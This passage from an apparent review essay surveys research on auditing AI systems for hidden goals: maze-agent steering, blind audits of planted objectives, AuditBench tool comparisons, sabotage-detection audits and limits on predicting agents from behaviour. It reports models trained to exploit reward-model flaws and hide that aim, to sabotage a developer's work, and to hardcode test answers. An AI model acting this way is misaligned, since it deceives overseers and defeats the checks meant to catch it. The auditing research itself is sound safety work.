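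When the researchers then raised a single activation out of 32,768, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. They measured their control by the average probability of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. It was also harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner.

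Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but that term may be too strong. The channels record where the cheese is, so editing them is like moving a shop on someone's map, which sends the person to the wrong street but doesn't change what they want to buy. Subtracting the activations that the cheese produces often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. None of these edits made the network look for a different kind of object.

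The unintended goal, the corner, was harder to control. Adding a certain pattern of activations strengthened the network's tendency to go there, but subtracting the pattern didn't weaken it. The researchers had located channels only for the cheese, so an inspector who looked no further would have found the goal that the training was meant to produce and missed the unintended one.

### Blind audits of language models

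In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden aim in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal its aim. The model also exploited other flaws described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of specific habits.

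The teams did not know the aim or how the model had acquired it. Three of the four found it. They searched the training data, prompted the model in ways that got around its concealment, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into more readable features. The team that failed could only converse with the model. But the researchers had described the aim in the training documents, so the model had absorbed a verbal description of it. A goal that emerged by accident might have no such description.

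AI agents can now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that uncovered hidden goals on their own. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools that such an agent might use. Its targets were 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess. The investigating agent got ten guesses per model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% using the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

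Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best tools of this kind, and how much they helped depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. This is discouraging for inspectors, because learning from examples is probably closer to how an unintended goal would arise.

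The investigating agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the features and in 1 of 16 without them.

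In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With this tool, the investigator succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. They also tried it on a copy of Marks's model that other researchers had built. The copy reported 2 of its 52 related behaviours without the add-on and 16 with it, including one that nobody had trained in directly. It never reported that the behaviours were aimed at getting a high score from the reward model. Perhaps it had no such aim stored. But the add-on had been trained to report only one behaviour per model, which may be why the aim went unreported, and the untrained behaviour among the 16 suggests that they had some common source.

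An audit can also succeed without looking for a stored goal. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour in test situations. The auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours, mostly by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because there were only a few damning examples among thousands of others. The audit was easy because the models had not been trained to hide the sabotage.

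Researchers planted the behaviour in all of these models, so the results could overstate or understate how easy natural behaviours are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves readable traces, which could make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found an opposite effect when they retrained 80 models, each with a hidden decision rule, using a method that did less damage to their other abilities. The more a model's general abilities improved, the better one common tool became at exposing its rule. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

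*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used it to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although nobody had planted such reasoning and neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. The tool sometimes makes unsupported claims, and a thought about a grader during one task isn't a lasting goal.

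Asking the model may still be enough if it answers honestly. *Pando* (2026) reports that when models explained their decisions faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every tool for inspecting their internals. Inspection helped only when the tool could isolate the features a decision depended on.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Watching a system for longer doesn't always reveal what it will do next, even if we know its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) for agents that act as if they were maximizing something according to a world model, without assuming that the agents actually store such a model.

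Their example is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B, and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. Two have healthy blood pressure, and both of these recover on B, but only one recovers on A. The other three have unhealthy blood pressure, so nobody has seen how they would respond if it were healthy. Overall, B cures three of the five types and A cures two, so the AI prescribes B.

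Now every patient starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. If the AI believes that two of the three other types will then recover on B and none on A, it expects B to cure four of the five types and A to cure one, so it keeps prescribing B. If it believes instead that none of the three will recover on B and all of them will on A, it expects B to cure two types and A to cure four, so it switches to A. Both beliefs fit everything we have seen the AI do and everything that happened to its patients.

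We can still put limits on how much better the AI thinks B is. Among all patients, 40% have healthy blood pressure and recover on B, and 20% have healthy blood pressure and recover on A. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 60% whose response nobody has seen. The AI's expected advantage for B, as a share of all patients, must therefore lie between

$$(0.4-0.2)-0.6=-0.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0.4-0.2)+0.6=0.8.$$

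Because this range includes zero, we can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had already had healthy blood pressure, with B curing all of them and A curing half, B's advantage would be at least $0.45-0.1=0.35$, and we could be sure that the AI would prescribe B. An agent is easier to predict when conditions are familiar and when we have watched it in several different environments.

If the AI's world model is slightly wrong even about familiar patients, with errors of up to 0.1 in its probabilities, the range widens to about −0.55 to 0.88. The AI might also have its own idea of health, which we can't observe. If we know only that a patient who recovers also counts as healthy by the AI's standard at least 90% of the time, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, we can't rule anything out from the AI's behaviour. The same is true if the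 AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but we don't know what.

These are worst-case limits, because they allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. Testers can also simulate the second drug and see what the AI does. But simulation doesn't help with situations they haven't thought of, or with a system that behaves well only because it suspects a test. This is one reason Arghal and colleagues also want to examine a model's internals. In the medical example, it would help to read what the AI believes about the three untested types of patient, which an inspector could do even if the goal itself were stored nowhere.

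### Reading the pieces or testing the habits

Hubinger expected inspectors to be able to read the objective of Barnett's switch-case agent as a list of cases. For the delivery robot that steals suitcases, one entry might be "if there is a label, take the object to the address on it". Barnett replied that once the list is full of special cases, calling it an objective explains nothing. We could equally say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display. He wanted the description that best helps people prevent failures. That suggests predicting how a system will respond to different kinds of situation and testing those predictions, without looking for an objective.

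Experiments could favour Hubinger's approach or Barnett's. Hubinger's would gain support if inspectors could write down a fairly short list from a network's internals and use it to predict behaviour in new situations. Changing one entry should also change everything that depends on it. For example, if engineers removed the rule about labels, the robot should stop taking both suitcases and labelled paintings in a gallery. Barnett's would gain support if every new test added another exception to the list, or if removing the rule stopped the robot from taking suitcases but not paintings. It would also gain support if people who had only watched the system predicted its behaviour as well as those who had read its internals.

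The evidence so far is mixed. On AuditBench, tools that use a model's inputs and outputs did better than tools that use its activations, which favours Barnett's approach as a method. But the copy of Marks's model also showed a behaviour that nobody had trained into it. This fits Hubinger's expectation better, since separate habits wouldn't normally produce a new one of the same kind. A fairer comparison would use faults that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* is a step towards this, as it measures how much better a model's behaviour can be predicted with a tool than without it.

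Both approaches would struggle with the case that worried Hubinger most, an agent whose own optimizing changes its objective. Even if an inspector read every entry correctly and a tester predicted every response, both results could be out of date by the time the agent finished its next long task.
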